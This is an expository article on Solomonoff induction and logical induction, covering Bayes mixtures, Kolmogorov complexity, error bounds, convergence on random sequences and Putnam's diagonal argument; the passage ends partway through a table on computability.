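# Solomonoff induction and logical induction as foundations for the beliefs of idealised agents

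## Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about logic

Solomonoff induction and logical induction are mathematical theories of what an ideal reasoner should believe. Solomonoff induction predicts the next item in a stream of observations by weighing every explanation that a computer program could express, giving more weight to simpler ones. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, such as open conjectures or claims about what a long computation will output, before anyone has proved or refuted them. Neither is a practical method, but theorists use them to model the beliefs of idealised agents, meaning decision-makers with far more computing time than any real machine has.

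Ray Solomonoff wanted a completely general account of inductive reasoning. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) treated induction as the extrapolation of a very long sequence of symbols. In one of his four models, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the length of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Logical induction came half a century later, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) described their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to a problem Solomonoff had left aside, namely uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows.

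Their own example shows the difference. Suppose you know exactly which program is running on a computer with an input wire and an output wire. You may still be unsure of the output because you do not know the input, which perhaps depends on a coin toss you did not see. Or you may know everything about the set-up but not have had time to work out the answer, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. The first kind of uncertainty is empirical, and removing it requires an observation, such as looking at the coin. The second kind is logical, and thinking alone can remove it. Most real problems involve both. An engineer may be unsure what load a bridge will carry and also unsure what her equations imply for a given load.

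### Predicting a sequence

The theory of empirical uncertainty starts from sequence prediction. Symbols from a fixed alphabet arrive one at a time, and a sequence predictor is a rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol, given all the symbols so far. Many problems fit this format, since anything that can be stored on a computer can be written as a string of bits. For example, predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven means predicting how a record of past observations continues. If P assigns a probability to every finite string, it also determines a sequence predictor, because the probability of the symbol a after the string x is P(xa)/P(x).

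A Bayesian reasoner gets P from a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν assigns its own probability ν(x) to every string x, and the reasoner gives each one a prior weight w(ν) before any data arrive. The reasoner's probability for x is then the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the Bayes mixture. As data come in, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

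Suppose a coin is either fair, with weight 0.9, or double-headed, with weight 0.1. Five heads in a row have probability 1/32 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the weight on the double-headed coin rises to about 78%, and the mixture gives a sixth head a probability of about 89%. Now suppose the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. The first tail rules out the double-headed hypothesis, so the reasoner becomes certain that the coin is fair and predicts heads with probability 50% forever. More tosses can't correct this, because the true hypothesis had zero prior weight and no evidence can raise a weight of zero.

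Most of the theory depends on the reasoner's prior containing a grain of truth, which means that it gives positive weight to the true hypothesis. If μ is the true hypothesis and w(μ) is its prior weight, the mixture then satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x. This relation is called dominance. P dominates Q if P gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that Q gives it. In the coin example, if the coin is double-headed, the mixture always gives the data at least a tenth of the probability that the truth gives them, no matter how long the record grows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses "grain of truth" as another name for dominance.

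Learning can succeed under a slightly weaker condition than dominance. Leike describes a process that produces 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, then behaves like a fair coin. A reasoner who believes in a fair coin from the start does not dominate this process, because on a run of t ones the ratio of the reasoner's probability to the true probability is (3/4)^t, which shrinks towards zero. But a 0 eventually appears with probability 1, and after that the reasoner's predictions are exactly right.

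The more serious difficulty is finding a set of hypotheses that is certain to include the truth. Solomonoff induction admits every computable hypothesis. This set seems broad enough for an environment that is a physical process, but less clearly so for one that contains other reasoners of the same kind. If one agent's policy is missing from the set that another agent considers, the natural fix is to add it. But that changes the second agent's beliefs and so may change its policy, which must now be in the first agent's set. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* identifies this circular dependency as the core of the grain-of-truth problem for several agents.

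 That paper, from 2025, traces the general problem back to Kalai and Lehrer's work in game theory in 1993.

### Programs, complexity and approximation

Admitting "everything computable" requires a precise notion of a program. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's minimal model of a computer, has a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on its tape, much as an ordinary computer runs any software.

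Once we fix a universal machine, we can measure the simplicity of a string x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop can print the 9s, but the random number almost certainly has no description much shorter than its own digits, which amount to about 3,300 bits. Most strings cannot be compressed much either. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

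K here is the prefix version, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−length) therefore sum to at most 1 over all programs, so they can serve as a prior. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that runs on one machine and interprets programs for the other. Solomonoff proved this invariance theorem. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he also introduced "Kolmogorov" complexity itself, as an auxiliary concept, at about the time Andrei Kolmogorov began to lecture on the subject in Moscow.

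Programs are awkward hypotheses in one respect, because some of them stop printing output. For example, a machine might read a single random bit, then print 0s forever if the bit is 0, or print one 0 and run forever without printing more if the bit is 1. Its output starts with 0 for certain, but continues to 00 with probability only 1/2 and to 01 with probability 0. The remaining probability of 1/2 is not assigned to any continuation. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities to strings that allows for this missing probability. It assigns the empty string at most 1, and each string at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol continuations. If both relations are always equalities, the semimeasure is an ordinary probability measure. The theory allows for missing probability because no program can determine, for every machine, whether it will stop printing.

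The same obstacle, Turing's halting problem, makes many of the quantities in this subject impossible to compute exactly. The degree of incomputability matters, and Leike and Hutter (2015) rank these quantities by it in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Three of the levels are relevant here.

- A computable quantity is one that a program can work out to any accuracy you ask for. Example: the probability 2^(−n) that a fair coin produces a particular string of n bits.
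- A lower semicomputable quantity is one that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. Example: the probability that a universal machine, reading coin flips as its program, prints something that begins with x. Run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) whenever one of them prints x.
- A limit-computable quantity is one for which a program's estimates converge but may move up and down on the way. Example: the probability of the next symbol under that same distribution, since it is a quotient of two rising estimates.

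At the lowest level, one knows how accurate the answer is. At the third, limit-computability, one can stop the program at any time and read off a preliminary answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to tell whether it has. Leike and Hutter treat limit-computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal model, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot approximate anything at a higher level. The distribution in the second example is the universal mixture, which Solomonoff induction uses to make predictions.

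### Proof and logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is easiest to describe using a formal theory, which consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms about zero, the successor of a number, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. It has infinitely many axioms, but a program can list them. A proof is a finite chain of sentences in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, such as the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A computer can check any proof, and by running through all possible proofs it will eventually find every theorem. But there is no general method for deciding when to stop searching, so a sentence may have a proof even if a million years of search haven't found one.

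Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory with a listable set of axioms and enough arithmetic has independent sentences, which it can neither prove nor disprove. For Peano arithmetic, one such sentence states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Claims about individual digits of π, by contrast, can each be settled by a finite calculation. A reasoner with limited time can be uncertain about both kinds of sentence, and should not become certain of either without grounds. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) traces this demand, that extreme beliefs about mathematics should rest on proof, to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

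Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B holds in every situation where A holds, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). Let A be the claim that 1 + 1 = 2, and let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, B follows from arithmetic, so every claim implies it, including A. The reasoner must then be at least as sure of B as of A. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation of B, so P(B) must be zero. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give B a probability of about 10%, but this breaks the rules in either case. A strict Bayesian must therefore be logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem as early as 1950.

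One option is to suspend the rule until somebody has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a relaxation of this sort in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not specify which probabilities to hold before the proof is found, which is the problem to be solved. Some probabilities are clearly better than others even then. For example, someone who has not run a certain program can still see that it cannot output both 0 and 1 on input 7, and should give those two claims probabilities that sum to no more than 1.

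Solomonoff induction assumes that the reasoner has no uncertainty about logic. Its mixture uses ν(x) for every hypothesis ν, as if the reasoner knew what each program predicts without running it.

The best-known argument for keeping the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The philosopher Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes both a sentence and its negation to degree 0.51, and so will pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the bettor spends $1.02 to receive $1.

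How much this proves is disputed. Ramsey made the point only in passing, according to the main Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and Rathmanner and Hutter note that people's bets do not always reveal their beliefs. For example, a poker player who bluffs bets on a hand he believes is weak. They put more trust in a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946, which derives the same axioms from general requirements on degrees of belief. Because the axioms are the same, Cox's theorem does not help with π.

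Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookie can run a Dutch book against someone just by knowing a logical fact that the victim does not. If you charge 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a particular digit of π is 7, and the buyer has already calculated that it is, you are certain to lose 90 cents. By this standard, anyone who is not logically omniscient is irrational, so the standard is useless for judging limited reasoners. The logical induction criterion still uses bookies but restricts them to strategies that an efficient program could carry out.

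### What an agent needs from its beliefs

An agent whose plan depends on the long run needs accurate beliefs about the long run, which good predictions of the next symbol do not guarantee. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for prediction, gives probability (t + 1)/(t + 2) to another 0 after t zeros in a row. If the sequence really is all zeros, these forecasts become nearly perfect. But their product over the whole future is zero, so the rule always gives probability zero to "only zeros from here on". Leike argues that convergence to correct beliefs about the entire future, which he calls merging, is the essential property for general AI, because the agent has to know what its actions will entail. The agent also has to estimate the results of actions it does not take, and its observations may never reveal these. This is the weak point of AIXI, the agent that Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff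 induction.

If an agent is a deterministic program, then what it will do is a logical fact, like a digit of π, and an omniscient reasoner would already know it. To choose, the agent must still ask what would happen if its program returned a different output, even though that would contradict arithmetic. Classical logic allows any conclusion to be drawn from a contradiction, but in practice mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false give a definite and sensible answer about elliptic curves.

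The agent also needs beliefs about its own beliefs. It should know roughly what it thinks now, and it should expect its opinions on a hard problem to improve with more thought. Formal proof is a poor model for this expectation, because Gödel, Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser showed in the 1930s that strong forms of such self-trust are impossible for a system that relies on proof alone. Human mathematicians still trust their future reasoning fairly well, and Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a theory of probability that allowed similar trust.

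## How Solomonoff induction predicts, and its error bound

Solomonoff induction predicts with the universal mixture, a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. An older definition of the same predictor uses programs and coin flips. Most of the provable results about it, including the central bound on its errors, follow from dominance.

### Two definitions of the predictor

Suppose a universal machine reads fair coin flips as its program, one at a time, and never erases any output. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

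M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if the machine would no longer print x after losing any bits from the program's end. Without this restriction the sum would count some coin flips twice. If the input 0110 makes the machine print x, then 01100 and 01101 do so too, but any run of flips that starts with one of these also starts with 0110.

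Short programs get more weight, which Rathmanner and Hutter derive from treating all programs equally, without assuming a preference for simplicity. Suppose a program of at most 10 bits produces the data, and each of the 1,024 ten-bit inputs is equally likely. A 3-bit program can be padded to ten bits in 128 ways without changing its output, so it gets 128/1,024, or 2^(−3), of the total probability. An 8-bit program can be padded in only 4 ways, so it gets 2^(−8). What counts as equal treatment depends on the machine's programming language, which someone has to choose.

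The other definition is the Bayes mixture

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where ν ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. In the exact version that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives, these semimeasures form a numbered list, and K is the complexity of a semimeasure's number. One that appears several times in the list collects the weights of all its places. The list is also the reason for using semimeasures at all. A program can list every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but no program can list exactly the computable probability measures.

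The definitions are compatible, even though every program in the sum for M is deterministic and the mixture includes random hypotheses such as a fair coin. A universal machine can begin by reading a description of another machine T and then run T on the remaining program bits, which are coin flips and so supply the randomness. If the description takes k bits, the programs that begin with it contribute 2^(−k) times the probability that T prints x on random input. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the machines T generate exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so M is a weighted sum of them.

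Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) recount in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, meaning that the ratio M(x)/ξ(x) stays between two fixed positive numbers for every string x. Sterkenburg also presents an exact version, in which every M built on a universal machine equals some mixture with computable weights, and every such mixture equals some M. Dominance is a slightly wider property, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that some semimeasures dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure without being universal mixtures. The error bound covers these too, because its proof uses only dominance. From here on, M stands for the predictor in either form.

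M is a semimeasure, so the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit after a string x sum to less than 1. Solomonoff fixed this by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum instead of by M(x). Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this rescaling never lowers the probability of any string, so the rescaled predictor dominates everything that M dominates.

### How data change the weights

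At each step, the forecast is an average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. Bayes' rule updates these weights after every symbol. In terms of programs, updating eliminates every sequence of coin flips on which the machine prints output that doesn't match the data, and the remaining sequences keep their relative probabilities.

A mixture of three hypotheses illustrates the process. If the shortest programs for "always 1", "fair coin" and "alternate 1, 0" took 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 13/32, makes them add up to 1.

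| Data so far | Always 1 | Fair coin | Alternate 1, 0 | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8/13 | 4/13 | 1/13 | 11/13 (84.6%) |
| 1 | 8/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 9/11 (81.8%) |
| 11 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 | 17/18 (94.4%) |
| 111 | 16/17 | 1/17 | 0 | 33/34 (97.1%) |
| 1111 | 32/33 | 1/33 | 0 | 65/66 (98.5%) |

After 1111, "always 1" has an unscaled weight of 1/4, and the fair coin has 1/8 × 1/16 = 1/128, which is 32 times smaller. Scaled to sum to 1, the weight of "always 1" is 32/33, so the next bit is 1 with probability 32/33 + (1/33 × 1/2) = 65/66. The first 1 slightly lowers the probability that the next bit is 1, because "alternate" is consistent with it and now predicts a 0 with certainty, but the second 1 rules out "alternate".

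If the fifth bit were 0, only the fair coin would remain. The full mixture would still include many other hypotheses consistent with the data, such as "four 1s, then only 0s" or a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten.

The product of the forecasts in the last column is 65/104, or 0.625, after five steps, and it never falls below 8/13, or about 0.615, however many more 1s arrive. That limit is the share that "always 1" had at the start. So if the truth is "always 1", the mixture's total error over the whole infinite sequence is limited. Solomonoff's theorem extends this result to every computable source, including random ones.

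### The error bound

Let μ be the computable probability measure that generates a sequence of bits. The error at step t is the difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to a 1. If μ is a fair coin, for example, a forecast of 1/2 has no error, whichever bit comes next. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared errors is finite and at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2. The proof below follows the simplified version for general mixtures in Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*.

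**Dominance.** The weight of μ in the mixture is 2^(−K(μ)), so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), which rearranges to

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

for every string x of any length.

**The chain rule.** Relative entropy measures how far one forecast is from another. If y is the true probability of a 1 and z is the predicted one, it equals

D = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

It is zero when y = z and positive otherwise. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is the sum of the logarithms for the single steps. Averaging over the strings that μ generates gives

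E[D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ] = E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where x consists of the first n bits. The right-hand side does not grow with n, so the inequality also holds for the infinite sum.

**From relative entropy to squared error.** A standard inequality states that 2(y − z)² ≤ D. For instance, with y = 0.5 and z = 0.6 the left side is 0.0200 and the right side is about 0.0204. Applying this at every step gives the theorem:

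E[Σ (error at step t)²] ≤ (K(μ) ln 2)/2.

For the program version of M, the complexity K(μ) in this formula comes with an added constant that does not depend on the data.

If the source takes 100 bits to describe, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 34.7. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,466, even over an infinite sequence. The errors also tend to zero with probability 1, because an infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero.

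A bound on the average error still allows a small chance of a very bad run. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, limit that chance with a bound on the Hellinger distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. For a 100-bit source, the expected number of steps with a distance of at least 0.01 is at most about 6,931, and the probability of 8,931 or more such steps is below 1 in 20,000. Squared error is still the usual measure, and it is the main criterion in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which also includes Hellinger and relative-entropy versions.

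Complexity matters in this proof only because it sets the weight of μ. If μ had any other positive weight w, the same steps would give a bound of ln(1/w)/2, which is still finite. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains the predictor's success, and doubts that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, adds anything to that explanation. Simplicity does determine how good the bound is for each source. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that no other reasonable choice of weights gives much better bounds, since M also dominates the mixture those weights would produce. But this argument compares M only with other predictors in its own class, and doesn't show that sources in the world tend to have short programs.

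Dominance also gives correct beliefs about the distant future, which Laplace's rule does not provide. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that M merges with every computable measure. Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the observations come from any computable process that never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that none will ever appear tends to 1. The observations don't have to be independent, and the population of ravens can be infinite.

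### Sequences without randomness

The error bound is simpler and stronger for a computable sequence with no randomness. In this case μ gives probability 1 to a single sequence, so dominance means that M gives every initial segment of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). This probability is the product of M's forecasts for the bits in the segment. Each forecast of 1/2 or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most K such forecasts, since more would push the product below 2^(−K). If the sequence has a 100-bit program, someone who always bets on the bit with the higher forecast makes at most 100 mistakes.

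The probabilities that M gives to the wrong bits also add up to at most K ln 2, or about 69.3 when K is 100 bits. Leike's general theorem gives a limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program in the deterministic case, so the halving argument's limit is slightly tighter. An observer can't work out from either limit how many mistakes are left. Someone who knows one program for the sequence can calculate a valid limit, but there may be a shorter program, and no algorithm can always find the shortest.

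A predictor can't do much better in general. Consider the 1,024 sequences that begin with some ten-bit string and continue with 0s, all initially equally likely. Whatever rule a predictor follows, one of these sequences contradicts all of its first ten guesses. The halving argument's bound is also ten mistakes, so it can't be improved in this case. Hutter makes the same point for larger collections of hypotheses, where the number of mistakes can be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

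### Wrong guesses and other losses

When the source is random, even a perfectly informed predictor sometimes guesses wrong, and the squared-error bound isn't enough to determine how many extra mistakes M makes. In Hutter's example, the informed predictor's chance of a mistake at step n is about 1/n², while M's is about 1/n. The squared differences have a finite sum, yet the expected number of mistakes would be finite for the informed predictor and infinite for M.

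This can't actually happen, because the bound on relative entropy is stronger than the bound on squared error. Let both predictors guess the symbol they consider most likely, and let E be the expected number of mistakes that the informed predictor makes in the first n steps. Hutter proves that M makes at most

H + √(4EH + H²)

more mistakes on average, where H is at most K(μ) ln 2. For a 100-bit source on which the informed predictor makes 10,000 mistakes, M makes at most about 1,736 more, or 17%. At a million mistakes the excess is at most about 16,700, or 1.7%. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many mistakes, so does M.

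Some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.2. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, which here means carrying the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 20%. If M gives 25% when the true probability is 15%, its user carries the umbrella for a loss of 0.2, while going without would mean an average loss of 0.15. The forecast is off by 0.1, and the extra expected loss is 0.05.

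With two possible outcomes and losses between 0 and 1, the extra loss at any step is at most twice the error in the forecast. Together with the main theorem, this limits the expected total extra loss over n steps to √(2n · K(μ) ln 2). For a 100-bit source and a million steps, the limit is about 11,800, or 0.012 per step, and the limit per step shrinks as n grows. Hutter extends the theory to general loss functions, games of chance, larger alphabets and delayed feedback. All these results assume that the predictor's choices don't affect the data, which is not true of most agents.

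### When the errors come

The theorem limits the total error but not its timing. A very short program can print 0s for the first 10^100 steps and 1s after that. At the switch, M will assign a probability close to 1 to another 0, and the next bit will be a 1. The theorem still holds for this sequence. The 3,466 steps in the earlier example could come at the start or be scattered over an enormous stretch of time.

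Rathmanner and Hutter show that, for a computable sequence, the probability M gives to the wrong bit at step n is 2^(−K(n)), up to constant factors that depend on the sequence. If all bits so far are 1s, the main alternative is that the run ends at exactly step n, which takes about K(n) bits to describe. So M gives a 0 more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. Both probabilities are tiny, though the difference between them looks absurd. The difference would also be less sharp for an observer who had lost count.

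Because of these peaks, no computable rate of convergence can be guaranteed. However slow the rate, there are infinitely many steps n simple enough for the error to exceed it. Leike's description of the convergence as slower than any computable function can be true only at the peaks, since the errors have a finite sum and are therefore below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of the steps t.

A better guarantee is available once some data have arrived. After n observations, the expected total of the future Hellinger distances is at most (K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ|x) is the number of bits needed to describe the source to someone who already has the data x. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with an endless repetition of one image that takes a million bits to describe. The initial bound is on the order of a million, but after the image has appeared once, the source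 can be described as "repeat that", and the new bound is very small. If the future will be unlike the past, K(μ|x) stays large. The predictor can't tell which case it is in, so the bound only measures how much error a departure from uniformity could cause and doesn't justify assuming that nature is uniform.

A small error can also be large relative to the probability of a rare event. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) and a 0 otherwise. With probability 0.45, no 1 ever appears. If only 0s have appeared so far, M's probability of a 1 at step n is about 2^(−K(n)), which is at least roughly 1/n². So M overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n, even though its absolute error tends to zero. This is harmless for losses between 0 and 1, but it could matter if the possible losses grew faster than the events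 became rare.

### Random sequences on which the predictions don't converge

The theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could in principle land heads forever. That sequence is obviously not random, but the theorem leaves open whether M converges on every sequence that looks typical of its source.

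Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness makes "typical" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as a check that its long-run frequencies are right. Leonid Levin showed that this is equivalent to there being a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every initial segment x of the sequence. No alternative in the mixture then ever gives the data more than a fixed multiple of the probability μ gives it. An endless run of heads fails this condition for a fair coin, because μ(x) halves with every toss while M(x) stays above a positive constant.

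A universal mixture's forecasts need not converge to the true probabilities on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal mixture M′ and a sequence α that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, on which the forecasts of M′ do not converge to 1/2. Li and Vitányi's standard textbook had contained an incorrect proof that convergence holds on all such sequences.

They start from any universal mixture M and build α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if that keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. One of the two bits always meets this limit, because the probabilities of the two continuations can't sum to more than the probability of the string before them. So M(x) ≤ 2^(−n) whenever x is the first n bits of α, which makes α random for a fair coin. No program can compute α, but a program can approximate it. As the program's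 estimates of M rise, its approximations to α only move forward in dictionary order.

Next, let ν be the fair coin's probability restricted to the sequences that come before α in dictionary order. This ν is lower semicomputable because the approximations to α only move forward. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, ν predicts the 0 with certainty, because any sequence that matches α before that 0 but has a 1 in its place comes after α and gets no probability. It also gives the prefix of α ending in that 0 at least half as much probability as the fair coin does, since every sequence that continues the prefix with a second 0 comes before α.

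The final step is to mix eight parts of ν with one part of M to get M′, which still dominates everything that M dominates. But M′ gives the 0 at each of these places a probability of at least 2/3, although the fair coin's probability is 1/2. This happens infinitely often, because the pattern 01 starts at about one position in four in a random sequence. Because α is random, M′ has no long-run advantage over the fair coin, so forecasts below 1/2 for the true bits elsewhere must offset the extra probability on these 0s.

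Hutter and Muchnik's result left open whether a different M might avoid the problem, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still listed the question as unsolved. Lattimore and Hutter then proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

Hutter and Muchnik constructed a narrower mixture, W, that converges on every random sequence of every computable source. W is lower semicomputable and mixes all computable measures with semimeasures that are very close to being measures. It does not dominate the other semimeasures, but it still dominates each computable measure, so it also has a finite error bound. A fair coin produces sequences like α with probability zero, so although M lacks the elegant property of converging on every random sequence, its error bound is no weaker.

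### Sources that no program can compute

The error bound requires μ to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, because every physical system we know of seems to obey computable laws. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and hard to evaluate. Without this assumption, every guess based on M can be wrong. This happens if the source always outputs whichever bit is less likely under M. Such a source isn't computable, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

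A weaker guarantee holds for every sequence, whatever its source. It is stated in terms of logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A forecast of 1/2 loses one bit, and a forecast of 1% loses about 6.6 bits. M's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant, which is the complexity of that predictor in bits. The proof applies the dominance inequality with that predictor in place of μ. On the hostile sequence, M loses at least one bit per symbol, but no computable predictor can do better by more than this constant. Sterkenburg treats this as a shift from reliability to optimality, since M isn't guaranteed to succeed but does nearly as well as any computable method could. The guarantee covers only total loss, so it doesn't imply that M's forecasts converge on every sequence where some computable predictor's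 forecasts do.

M also predicts well on some mildly incomputable sources. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability r, a number that no program can compute. M gives probability zero to the claim that the long-run frequency is exactly r, so its probabilities for the whole future never become correct. But there are computable numbers as close to r as you like, and Leike shows that M's forecasts for the next toss still become accurate at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Rathmanner and Hutter give a general reason, which is that on any source, M's total relative entropy exceeds that of any computable mixture by at most a constant. Laplace's rule is a simple computable mixture that predicts well for every coin. M's total error may therefore grow without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of tosses.

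Other sources are only partly predictable. In a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, every bit appears twice, and the choice of each pair follows no computable rule. The second bit of each pair is still easy to predict, because it copies the first. In 2009 nobody knew whether Solomonoff induction would learn to predict these copied bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane then proved that the rescaled version of M does, though the unscaled version can fail. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) bound the sum of squared errors on such bits by an exponential function of the length of the program for the pattern. They reduce this bound to a polynomial for classification rules whose programs run within a fixed computable time limit.

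## Where Solomonoff induction falls short: computability, choice of machine, hostile hypotheses

Solomonoff induction has an error bound that covers every computable source, but no program can compute its predictions. The bound also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. It does not restrict when the errors occur, which matters if some hypotheses contain beings who would benefit from a well-timed mistake.

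### Putnam's diagonal argument

For every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that defeats it at every step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 against Carnap's programme for a logic of induction. The sequence starts with a 0. To get each later bit, run the predictor on the bits so far, then write a 1 if it gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. The predictor is a program, so this recipe is a program too, and the sequence contains no randomness. After the first bit, the predictor never gives the true bit a probability above 1/2, so it does no better than a coin toss.

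The sequence 010101… defeats Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). Each bit in the sequence is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability, with 0 chosen in a tie. After 0, the probability of a 1 is 1/3, so the next bit is 1; after 01 it is 1/2, so the next is 0; after 010 it is 2/5, so the next is 1. The rule's forecasts stay close to 50% however long the alternation lasts. Adding "alternate 0 and 1" to the hypotheses produces a larger mixture that is also a computable predictor, so another sequence defeats it.

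The predictor's probability for the first n bits of its own diagonal sequence is at most 2^(−(n−1)), which shrinks to zero. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and dominating every computable source would require keeping that probability above some fixed positive number. So no computable predictor dominates every computable source. M does, so M can't be computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by applying the same argument directly to M.

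M is therefore not a counterexample to Putnam, whose argument was about any method that someone could actually carry out. Neth (2022) reports in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that Sterkenburg concluded that Solomonoff's theory does not escape the argument.

The argument also works for bets. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) considers a program that reads a price history and decides how many shares to hold, where a negative number is a bet that the price will fall. The market runs the same program and moves the price against any position the trader takes. Suppose the trader holds one share, then bets against one share, then holds nothing, and each move is 10%. The price goes from 100 to 90, 99 and 108.9, and the trader loses 10 and then 9. Anyone who has the trader's code can compute the price path in advance.

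Svozil presents this as a reformulation of known ideas, but he adds a converse. For any computable price path that moves every day, some computable trader profits every day, so no single market of this kind defeats every trader. He also examines traders whose positions a program can only approximate more and more closely. No general test can tell a tiny position from zero, so the market can't always move against it. One such trader gains on at least one day of every computable path in Svozil's class. But for every such trader, there is some computable path on which its running total never rises above zero.

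Predictors with approximate forecasts have the same weakness. At each step, at least one of the two possible bits has a forecast of 1/2 or less, so a program that keeps refining both forecasts will eventually find a bit whose forecast is certainly below 0.6. The sequence of these bits is computable, and the product of their forecasts still tends to zero.

### How far from computable

Leike and Hutter compare M with two common variants.

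| Version | Probability of a string | Forecast for the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| M, rescaled at each step so that forecasts sum to 1 | limit-computable | limit-computable |
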